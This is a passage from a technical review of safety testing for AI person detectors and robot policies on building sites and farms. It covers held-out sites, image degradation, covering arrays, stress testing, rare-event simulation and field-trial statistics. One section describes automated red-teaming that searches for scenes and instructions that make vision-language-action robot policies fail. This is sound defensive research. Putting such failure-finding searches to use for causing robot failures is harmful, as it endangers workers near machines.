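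AI could not plausibly have caused a gap this large. In Denmark, 23.9% of the businesses surveyed used AI. Suppose those businesses employed the same share of workers, and everyone else had Romania's recorded accident rate. To produce the Danish average, the accident rate in businesses using AI would have to be

(3,053 − 0.761 × 36) / 0.239 ≈ 12,660 per 100,000

That is about one worker in eight every year, or 350 times the rate elsewhere. A business also counts as using AI in the data whether it has a driverless forklift or software that sorts invoices.

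Among the 13 countries with the highest recorded accident rates, the rank correlation is only about 0.01, so the overall result depends heavily on the contrast with countries that record few accidents. This does not prove that differences in reporting explain the whole result, because 13 countries are few and a narrower range of accident rates tends to weaken a correlation. Verdes and colleagues mention differences in reporting and in the mix of industries, and state that their result does not establish causation.

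### Injuries that automation may prevent

Accident reports leave out workers who avoided injury because a machine did the dangerous part of the job. In Ohio, the annual number of robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. Robot use was growing over much of this period, so the trend is encouraging. However, the study did not calculate a rate per robot or per hour worked near one, and changes in employment or in the willingness to file claims could also have contributed to the decline.

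Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that found the physical intensity of jobs fell 4% and disability fell 5% with exposure to robots. They also cite research in developing countries that found injuries rose in the first years after robots arrived, then fell as safety regulation took effect. The gains may depend on how well workplaces manage the change. In *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries*, Carr says traditional robots have a good safety record, but also presents cases in which a laser-guided forklift and demolition robots crushed workers.

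Most of this evidence is about factory automation, so it cannot show whether learned systems make building sites or farms safer. The basic argument still applies, because a machine cannot hit people who no longer work near it. If automation reduces a crew around a loader from six people to two, the expected number of injuries falls by a third even if the risk to each remaining person doubles. But those two people are then at greater risk, which an overall injury count would not show.

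### Why injury records rarely identify learned systems

The US coding system for work injuries has no separate code for robots, let alone for machine learning. Layne therefore searched the written descriptions of injuries for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", then checked the matches by hand. This method would probably miss an injury involving a conventional wheel loader fitted with a machine-learning person detector, because the person writing the description would call it a loader.

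The descriptions are also short, at one to three sentences in the Ohio records. The national records omit brand names, so a researcher cannot look up the machine's model to learn whether it used machine learning. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* reports that investigators in Washington State also rely on keyword searches, and suggests that a standard classification for robot-related injuries would help.

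Silent failures are even harder to find. If a camera system fails to warn a worker about a suspended load and the load falls, the record may include only the falling object, because nobody thought to ask about an alarm that never sounded. A missed detection can also look like the worker's mistake. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, which included entering dangerous areas. That attribution may be accurate for fenced robots, but on an open site the machine's software may be responsible for detecting people who come close.

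Schulte and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents do not make it easy to retrieve cases involving workers. Even after someone finds a case, the manufacturer may be the only party with the detector's logs and training data. Suppose half of all accidents caused by unfamiliar inputs have a description that mentions automation, investigators obtain the logs for a fifth of those, and the manufacturer discloses enough about its training data in a tenth of the cases with logs. Only 1% of the accidents would then be confirmed as caused by unfamiliar inputs.

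## Which laboratory and simulation tests find these failures before deployment?

Few of these failures appear in accident records, so developers have to look for them before a machine starts work. Laboratory and simulation tests let them do this without putting anyone in front of a moving loader. The simplest useful test needs only recordings from places that were not in the system's training data.

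### Held-out sites

Suppose a developer has video from 20 building sites. A random split puts, say, 80% of all frames in the training set and the rest in the test set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the test mostly shows workers and backgrounds that the detector saw in training a fraction of a second earlier. A held-out test avoids this:

1. Label every recording with its site, date and contractor.
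2. Set aside all recordings from some of the sites before training starts.
3. Train the detector and choose its threshold using only the other sites.
4. Calculate recall for each held-out site, and for groups of workers within it, such as people kneeling at dusk.
5. Repeat the process with other sites held out, and report the worst result as well as the average.

How a dataset is split into training and test data can change which camera a farmer buys. Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, tested whether a near-infrared camera helps farm machines in Korea recognise the ground ahead. The dataset's own split kept each recording whole, but some recordings covered the same plots, so a plot could appear in both training and test data. With this split, near-infrared scored 0.339 at marking the edge of a paddy and colour scored 0.009.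 The score is the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by the total area they cover. When Kang split the data by location instead, near-infrared fell to 0.015 and lost its lead.

Those scores come from different images, so Kang also compared two near-infrared models on the same images from one location. Neither model had trained on these images, but one had trained on others from that location. That model scored 0.172, and the other scored 0.016. The first model had apparently learned features of the location more than features of the paddy edge.

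The effect also occurs outside paddies. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), keeping neighbouring scenes together lowered every model's score by 0.05 to 0.09 and reversed the order of the top two.

Testing at one held-out site is not enough, however. Kang found that colour and near-infrared together did better than colour alone at recognising tilled paddy by 0.032 at the first held-out location and 0.010 at the second, but did worse by 0.075 at the third. If a detector fails badly on a share q of all sites, the chance that n randomly chosen test sites include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 10%, there is a 59% chance that five test sites would include no bad site. The developer would need 29 sites for a 95% chance of including at least one.

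A subgroup can also score poorly by chance. Suppose a detector finds, on average, 90% of the people in each of 20 groups, and the test contains 30 people from each. There is a 78% chance that at least one group will show recall of 80% or less. Developers should therefore report how many people each group contains and test the worst group again with new recordings.

Holding out a season for testing can be impossible with existing data. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) considers testing each month's images with a model trained on earlier months. Only one test month would have contained more than one disease, and it had 35 images. Holding out a single series of photographs was easier, but other series from the same day usually stayed in the training data.

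Some statisticians object that tests of this kind are too pessimistic. Kang cites research showing that such tests can badly underestimate a map's accuracy within a region that the training data already cover. This objection applies to a tractor that will stay on the farm where its developers collected their data, but not to one sold to other farms or to a loader that moves to a new building site every few months. According to *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025), surveys of construction safety software repeatedly list differences between sites as a barrier to its use.

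A held-out site reveals that a detector fails there, but rarely why, because the light, ground, clothing and camera position all differ at once.

### Degrading the image

In a perturbation test, engineers add haze, blur, noise or darkness to images in which the detector finds a person, then check whether it still finds the person. They already know where the person is, so they don't have to label the images again.

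Haze has a simple physical model. If J is the brightness of a point in clear air and A is the brightness of the haze itself, the camera records

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

where t is the share of the light that gets through. Suppose a vest has brightness 0.8, the soil behind it 0.3 and the haze 0.7. With t = 0.25, the vest becomes 0.725 and the soil 0.6, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125. Since t falls with distance, a realistic test needs to know how far away each point is.

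Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, used distances from stereo cameras to simulate haze and defocus. They found that barely perceptible changes sometimes caused a catastrophic drop in the detection of people.

To measure the effect, they calculated how far an operator would have to lower the threshold to keep finding the person, and how many false alarms per image the lower threshold would produce. *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), the blog post that announced the study, shows the worst examples for a detector called MS-CNN. In these examples, moderate blur and haze raised the false alarm rate needed to keep detecting the person by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 100,000. For a camera taking ten frames a second, a thousandfold rise could turn one false alarm every 17 minutes into one every second.

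Those were the images with the largest changes, and the detectors are now old, but newer detectors have the same weakness. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on drone images of people in open country. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as an operator would have to, then applied nine kinds of degradation at three strengths. The table gives the recall of one detector, YOLOv11, at the greatest strength.

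| Condition | High-altitude images | Lower-altitude images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Smoke | 40.7% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 5.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 47.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The low-light images had about 1/22 of the original light, equivalent to a dim dusk rather than night. None of the three detectors found anyone in either set. Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, was at most 0.01.

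The darkened images probably still contained some of the information needed to find people. At the mildest level of darkness, the detector Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the high-altitude images, while another detector, RT-DETR, found none. Further training on mildly darkened images also raised recall at the darkest level from zero to between 6% and 19%.

Several details of the experiment limit what a buyer can conclude from such a table. Smoke and dust reduced overall contrast by nearly the same amount but had very different effects on recall, so equal contrast does not mean equal difficulty. Rain and blur looked far worse from high altitude largely because the software scaled them to the size of the image. The strongest blur was 100 pixels long in the high-altitude images and 16 in the others, although most people were a similar size in pixels in both. A supplier who reports recall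 under blur should therefore also report how large the people were in pixels.

A test that measures only recall can also miss an increase in false detections. In the lower-altitude images, simulated glare from water increased Faster R-CNN's false detections from 33 to 655. On a loader, a similar increase could cause many more needless stops.

These are drone images, and a worker behind a loader would appear much larger. But *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that the accuracy of three versions of YOLO and of RT-DETR also falls steadily on everyday photographs as degradation increases. Recall will differ on a building site, so developers have to run the test on their own images.

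### Changing one thing in a rendered scene

Engineers can render the same scene twice and change only people's posture, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Editing a photograph can darken it but cannot easily make a standing worker kneel. Because each person appears in both rendered versions, engineers can count how many people the model's output changes for.

Suppose a detector finds 150 of 200 workers when they stand and 120 when they kneel. In 36 cases it found only the standing version, and in 6 cases only the kneeling one. With b = 36 and c = 6, the fall in recall and its standard error are

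(b − c)/n = 30/200 = 15 percentage points

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √37.5/200 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

Two separate groups of 200 people with the same recall would give a standard error of 4.6 points for the difference between them. A developer would need about 2.3 times as many people to match the precision of a paired test. Results from people in the same scene are not independent, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole scenes.

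It is hard to change only one thing in these tests. In the Gritt experiment, the choice of human figures mattered as much as their posture, so engineers should repeat the comparison with several bodies, sets of clothing and camera positions. They should also change a detail that ought to be irrelevant, such as the colour of a distant container. If that changes recall just as much, the effect they found is probably a quirk of the rendering.

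A pair of renderings can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions are combined. A detector may recognize a kneeling worker in daylight and a standing worker at dusk, but not a kneeling worker at dusk. Engineers can find this failure by rendering all four combinations, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of factors.

### Covering combinations

Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Combination testing uses a covering array, a smaller list of tests in which every pair of values from different factors appears together at least once.

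A small example has three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Posture | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Standing | Dry |
| 2 | Day | Kneeling | Muddy |
| 3 | Dusk | Standing | Muddy |
| 4 | Dusk | Kneeling | Dry |

The ten larger factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of these, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. For ten factors with only two values each, *FairSense* (2025) gives an array of 12 tests instead of all 1,024 possible tests.

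The combinatorial method comes from software testing, where most failures depend on only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes it as a good fit for learned object detectors too, but recommends adding other tests, such as random ones, because a failure may depend on a combination of more parameters than the test array covers.

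The small table has such a gap, because all four tests pass if the detector fails only when a worker kneels at dusk on muddy ground. In the larger example, 40 tests cover at most 40 of the 125 combinations of values for any three factors, or 32%. Danger on a road can easily depend on three factors, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car's speed, the visibility and the distance to a pedestrian. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests, which is still practical in simulation.

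The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the factors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that engineers have to reduce continuous quantities to a limited number of values. If they reduce distance to 5, 10 and 20 metres, they may miss a failure at 7 metres.

Combining two factors into one makes the test stricter, as *M³-Test* (2026) illustrates with a comparison on questions about images. For a building site, engineers could combine five kinds of weather and five levels of light into a single factor with 25 values. Pairing each value with each of five postures would then cover every combination of weather, light and posture, but would require at least 125 tests.

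One image per combination is also too few for a learned system, because a detector that misses half of the workers in some situation has a 50% chance of passing. With images of five different workers per combination, that chance drops to about 3%.

Combination testing gives common and very rare situations equal weight, so a developer cannot tell from a list of failed tests which accident is most likely.

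### The most likely path to an accident

Many accidents develop over several seconds. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A disturbance is anything outside the machine's control, such as a worker's next step or a cloud of dust. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the aim as

maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the last state is a failure

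Here xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ is the state of the simulation at time t, and p is the probability of that disturbance in that state (a probability density if the disturbance is continuous). Multiplying p over all steps gives the likelihood of the whole sequence.

Likelihood matters because a simulator can produce a collision with almost any machine if it makes people behave strangely enough. Suppose a loader hits a worker who suddenly sprints behind it, which has a probability of 1 in a million. It also hits a worker who kneels while dust drifts past and a wheel slips. If those three events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 20, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so developers should deal with that accident first.

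The search uses reinforcement learning, with a program that chooses the disturbances and receives a reward:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is how close the run came to a failure, such as the smallest gap between loader and worker
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every other step

The penalty −d guides the program towards near misses before it has found any collision. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a more likely sequence scores higher. For the two accidents above, the logarithms are −13.8 and −9.0, so the program ranks the second higher.

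Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. In one, a pilot was told to climb and took five seconds to respond. The aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers while the system was still changing.

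The 18% is the success rate of the search, not the risk to passengers. In the other 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had failed to find one. In a broad set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%.

A variant of adaptive stress testing runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for accidents that only one of them has. A developer who has retrained a person detector could use it to check whether the update has created new failures. Researchers still use adaptive stress testing, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship control systems.

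A related search varies the worker's behaviour. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) simulated a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes finished parts away. The worker can walk, pick up a part, wait or put the part down. Six actions in a row give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, but only 266 are possible, because the worker cannot put down a part before picking it up.

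The program first simulated sequences close to the normal routine. It then varied the worker's walking speed and where they put the part, starting with the sequences that had the highest risk score r:

- r = 0 while the robot moves slowly
- r = e^(−d) if it moves fast at a distance d from the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it hits the worker with force F, where F_max is the permitted limit

The researchers had deliberately built safety flaws into the workplace. In 500 simulations, the guided search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With only 300 simulations, the two did equally well. Guidance helped only modestly in this small example, though it may help more when there are too many possible sequences to sample well. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes an earlier version, tested on six industrial workplaces,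 in which a simulated human learns to provoke unsafe situations.

Neither the aircraft study nor the robot study simulated a camera with a learned detector. To find out-of-distribution failures, a simulation has to render images for the real detector to process. Engineers sometimes save time by instead giving the simulated machine a fixed chance of missing each person. If they measured that chance with standing workers, they will not learn from the search that kneeling is dangerous.

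### Estimating how often failures occur

A developer who knows that an accident can happen still needs to know how often. The direct approach is to draw situations at random with their natural frequencies, simulate N of them and count the failures:

P̂ = (number of failures)/N

If a failure has a small probability P, estimating P from N simulations gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(NP). For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million simulations.

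Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the natural probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{failure in run i}

The last factor is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a worker kneels behind the loader at dusk in one manoeuvre out of 10,000, and the engineers raise this to half of all simulated manoeuvres. Each failure in this situation then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 100 collisions, all with kneeling workers at dusk, the estimate is

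P̂ = 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002

or one collision in 50,000 manoeuvres. With natural frequencies, the engineers would have needed about five million runs to see 100 collisions.

Engineers often don't know in advance which situations to simulate more often. The cross-entropy method starts with a guess, runs a batch of simulations, and shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous ones. It repeats this several times before making the final estimate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used the method for self-driving cars, varying the behaviour of other drivers and the starting positions and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the technique has since received much attention for cars and aircraft.

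The estimate is valid only if q gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. If the simulation never includes a worker lying down, the total leaves out accidents to workers in that position. A chance that is too small can also be a problem. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the simulated situations cover the dangerous ones poorly, because a few rare runs then have enormous weights.

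The natural frequencies, p(x), also have to be right. If workers actually kneel behind the loader at dusk in one manoeuvre out of 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many simulations the engineers run. On a new building site, p(x) is often the least certain number in the calculation.

### Scenes and instructions that defeat robot policies

The benchmarks for robot policies described earlier use changes that researchers chose in advance. An automated search can instead look for the weaknesses of one particular policy. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, developed such a search, called Q-DEG, for a simulated robot arm that moves a bowl on a table:

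1. The program proposes a scene by changing 25 numbers, which set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and of reflections.
2. It adjusts the scene if the instruction no longer fits. "Pick up the bowl next to the plate" makes no sense if the bowl is at the other end of the table.
3. The policy tries the task four times.
4. The program compares the policy's internal features with those from earlier scenes. It favours a scene that causes more failures than similar ones, or that produces unfamiliar features.

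The last step keeps the program from finding the same weakness hundreds of times. Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the normal scene and with a search that rewarded only failures. The table shows how often three policies succeeded on the scenes each method found.

| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Random changes | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
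| Search for failures only | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

Except for the normal scenes, every set contains only scenes in which the policy had already failed at least once, so the percentages show that weaknesses exist but don't measure how often a robot would fail at work. Q-DEG was most useful for π0.5, which was the strongest of the three policies on normal scenes and had weaknesses that were harder to find by chance. On the weakest policy, simple random changes produced lower success rates than Q-DEG did.

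Zhao and colleagues also discarded scenes in which all four attempts failed, because they wanted successful attempts for further training. A safety tester should keep those scenes, since they may include the most dangerous ones. The tester would also need a score that separates dangerous failures from harmless ones.

Further training on the successful attempts raised π0.5's success rate on new Q-DEG scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%, while its success rate on normal scenes fell slightly, to 95.6%. But on scenes from the search that looked only for failures, the success rate rose only from 55.0% to 58.0%, so fixing the weaknesses that one search finds may barely reduce others.

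Other searches vary the object or the instruction. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found that small changes to an object's shape caused catastrophic failures in grasping and insertion. Zhao and colleagues describe a companion method, Q-DIG, that keeps the scene fixed and searches for instructions that describe the task correctly but still make the policy fail. Testers could use the same approach on a robot that takes spoken commands to find ordinary ways of asking it to stop that do not work.

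Running thousands of trials on a real robot would be slow and could damage it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a method meant to predict which changes in conditions will make a robot's control policy fail, without running the robot. It uses only the policy's training data and written descriptions of the changes. The predictions can help testers choose a few situations to stage with real equipment.

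### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

Huck and colleagues point out that an oversimplified simulation can produce hazards that do not exist and, worse, hide real ones. Their simulated worker could not stray from the expected walking path, so the search would not have found an accident caused by a shortcut. The aircraft simulation left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful, so it overstated how often they would suddenly steer towards another aircraft.

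Engineers can check a simulation by restaging some of its scenes with the real machine and a dummy, but they need to restage scenes that passed as well as scenes that failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 simulated scenes end in a collision, and 40 of those collisions recur when restaged. Those results alone would make the simulation look reliable. Suppose the engineers also restage 50 of the 950 scenes that passed, and 5 end in a collision. Then about 95 of the 950 probably would, and the simulation predicted only 40 of about 135 real collisions, or 30%. This figure is rough because, with only 50 of the passes restaged, the true share of collisions among all 950 could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

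Published checks of this kind are usually smaller and less direct. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran one of their detectors on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of the 759 people. That is close to the simulated result, but the photographs showed city streets, so darkness may not be the only reason the detector missed people. Testing it on the same streets by day would separate the effect of darkness from that of the setting. After further training on artificially darkened images, the detector's recall on the darkest simulated images rose from zero to 19%, but it found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs. Testing only in simulation would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the extra training.

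Zhao and colleagues moved their policies from simulation to a real robot arm and ran each policy 20 times on each of two tasks. The original policy often reached for the same empty part of the table, much like the memorised movements in earlier benchmarks. Training on Q-DEG's scenes made the gripper reach the right bowl more consistently. This is good evidence that the search found a real weakness in how the original policy reached for a bowl, but the trials involved no people.

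Even a perfectly realistic simulation tests only the factors that someone has included, and a learned model may fail because of others. If none of the ten factors in a covering array describes what workers carry, a detector could pass all 9.8 million combinations and still miss someone carrying a sheet of reflective insulation. A search program has the same limit because it can change only the parameters its designers chose.

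Tests at held-out sites can reveal failures that no one thought to test for, because each new site brings its own differences. For example, if a roofing crew there carries sheets of reflective insulation, the test may show that the sheets can hide a person. Engineers can then add the sheets to the simulator and find the distances, angles and light levels at which this happens.

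## How much can field trials prove?

A field trial puts the real machine, with its own sensors and computer, in front of real people or dummies. This avoids many of the doubts about realism that limit simulation, but developers can run far fewer trials. How much the trials can prove depends on how many there are and how closely their conditions match those at work.

### A live detection test for farm robots

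The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) develops standards, training and tests for farm robots in the UK. According to the University of Lincoln's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025), the network's members are the university, Harper Adams University, the UK Agri-Tech Centre and the Manufacturing Technology Centre.

ARRNet's sequence of tests has three stages. The first, ARRNet's *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests* (2025), runs the robot's detector on recorded images. It has no fixed pass mark, though it suggests 90% precision and 90% recall as possible targets. The second stage, ARRNet's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), is the first to involve real people:

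1. Testers mark out a straight path, 10 to 20 metres long and 2 to 4 metres wide, in an outdoor setting such as a strawberry polytunnel. The robot stays still with its autonomous mode switched on.
2. They place a person, dummy or object within range of the robot's sensors, or move one across their view.
3. The robot gives a sound or a visual signal if it detects something.
4. An observer records whether it did, with the time and distance if available.
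5. The testers repeat this with different distances, angles, lighting, obstructions and targets.

One dummy stands 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, and another moves on a trolley. The real adults wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, sometimes carry a tray or box, and may be partly hidden. The objects include cardboard boxes and a trolley about a metre high.

The score is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials. The observer also notes false detections, but these do not lower the score, so a robot that signalled constantly would get 100%. The procedure sets no minimum detection rate and no minimum number of trials.

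The test procedure specifies firm, dry ground, a temperature of 10 to 30 °C and lighting of 100 to 1,000 lux. This excludes mud, frost, night, late dusk, when the light is below 10 lux, and bright daylight, which often exceeds 10,000 lux. The procedure does not mention people who are kneeling, bending or lying down. The robot is also stationary during the test, so its camera does not shake or blur as it would on rough ground. Fixed conditions make it easier to compare robots, but a robot could detect everyone in this test and still miss a worker kneeling at dusk.

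The robot drives in the third stage, ARRNet's *Safety: Stopping and Collision Avoidance Tests* (2025), but the lighting, ground and dummy heights stay the same. This stage does have a pass mark. The robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within 0.5 seconds, keep a clearance of at least 300 millimetres and never collide. Testers repeat each trial at least five times.

A buyer who needs evidence from worse weather can use the Austrian service described in agrifoodTEF's *Testing of the person detection function of a robot*. It tests robots outdoors in rain, sunshine and diffuse light, either in its own fields or on the customer's land. Covering all the relevant conditions can take a year or more, partly because some occur only in winter.

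### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 100 trials without a miss, the bound is about 3%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such trials. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table gives exact values.

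| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 0% |

Five successful repeats of a field trial prove very little. They prove even less if they all use the same dummy in the same place, because they are then not independent.

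*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true failure rate were above the 95% upper bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the detector is good enough. A single miss in 3,000 trials raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

Even a miss rate of 0.1% may be too high. If 50 people a day come near a loader and its detector misses 0.1% of them, it misses one person every 20 days on average. Most of those people will be out of the loader's path or will move away in time, so injuries should be much rarer.

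### One dangerous failure in a million hours

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate λ per hour. The chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% at t ≈ 3/λ. For some protective functions, safety standards set limits on the order of one dangerous failure in a million hours. To support that limit, the machine must run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one machine running day and night, or 1,500 machine-years at 2,000 working hours a year.

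The requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 loaders, each working 2,000 hours a year, would still have about two dangerous failures a year at that rate.

Engineers have known for decades that very low failure rates take too long to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft computer allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

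They also examined whether developers could get there sooner by fixing each fault as it appeared. Extrapolating from the faults found in six real programs, they calculated that finding the last fault developers had to fix would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, they calculated the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

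R = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is thus only an even chance of another 1,000.

In their data from one command and control system, fixing faults gave diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the rare ones that remain take much longer to appear, which is Koopman's argument about rare surprises applied to software.

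In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. They reject the reading of their work as setting a fixed limit. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt with these is whether the simulation is accurate.

### When the site or the software changes

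The rule of three limits the miss rate only in the conditions of the trial. Suppose a detector finds 3,000 standing people in daylight without a miss, and 2% of the people behind a working loader are kneeling at dusk. The trials put no limit on the miss rate for those people, so the bound for everyone is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

That is about twenty times the bound from the trial. If the 3,000 trials had included the right proportion of kneeling workers, 60 would have involved them, and the bound for that group would still be about 5%.

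Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much harder the second was. The difficulty is just as great for a detector that moves from one building site to the next. Summer trials on a farm are likewise poor evidence about winter on the same farm.

A software update causes a similar problem, because the new version has no trial hours of its own. If 100 loaders run day and night and receive an update every month, each version runs for about 73,000 hours, which supports a limit of one failure in about 24,000 hours. Ten years of operation would not improve that figure unless the developers could show that each update was at least as safe as the version before. This is difficult to show for a learned system, because retraining can improve detection overall but make it worse for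 some group of workers.

Dependence between trials weakens the bounds too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for a failure being more or less likely right after another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that a very long run without failures could eventually reduce the confidence an assessor could justify if they had any doubt that the trials were independent. A long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy, as when a loader works for three dry months beside the same experienced crew.

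### Starting from earlier evidence

Engineers usually have evidence besides trial hours, such as results from held-out sites, simulations and similar machines. In a Bayesian analysis, they express this evidence as a prior probability and update it with the trial results. Different engineers can defend different priors, so some researchers use conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this method takes the few facts about the prior that an assessor can defend and finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

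Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, applied the method to autonomous vehicles. They did not try to prove a very low failure rate, and asked how long a fleet could keep operating with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap. Their calculation can be written with three quantities:

- P is the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap in its intended use.
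- k is the length of the future period divided by the length of the past period without mishaps.
- x is the chance that a system with such a fault would have got through the past period anyway.

The probability of no mishap in the future period is then

[P + (1 − P)x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The chance of no mishaps in the next period, given none so far, is the chance of none in either period divided by the chance of none in the first. Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69 and the result is about 95%. One year without mishaps would then justify five more years with the same number of machines.

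This is much more useful than waiting 342 years, but it depends heavily on P. To be 95% confident about a future period 100 times as long as the past one, an assessor needs a P of about 0.95 before the trial starts, so the trial adds almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini had already made this point, writing that an engineer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours essentially has to believe it beforehand.

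A high P is also hard to defend for a learned person detector, because every published test shows such detectors missing some people. Bishop and colleagues consider a high P plausible mainly for very simple safety monitors in controlled places, and they name a heavy truck in an open-pit mine among the easier cases. The method therefore suits a laser scanner that stops the truck better than the detector that recognises people. A single mishap, however unlucky, also proves that the system has a fault and reduces the calculated confidence to zero.

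### Near misses

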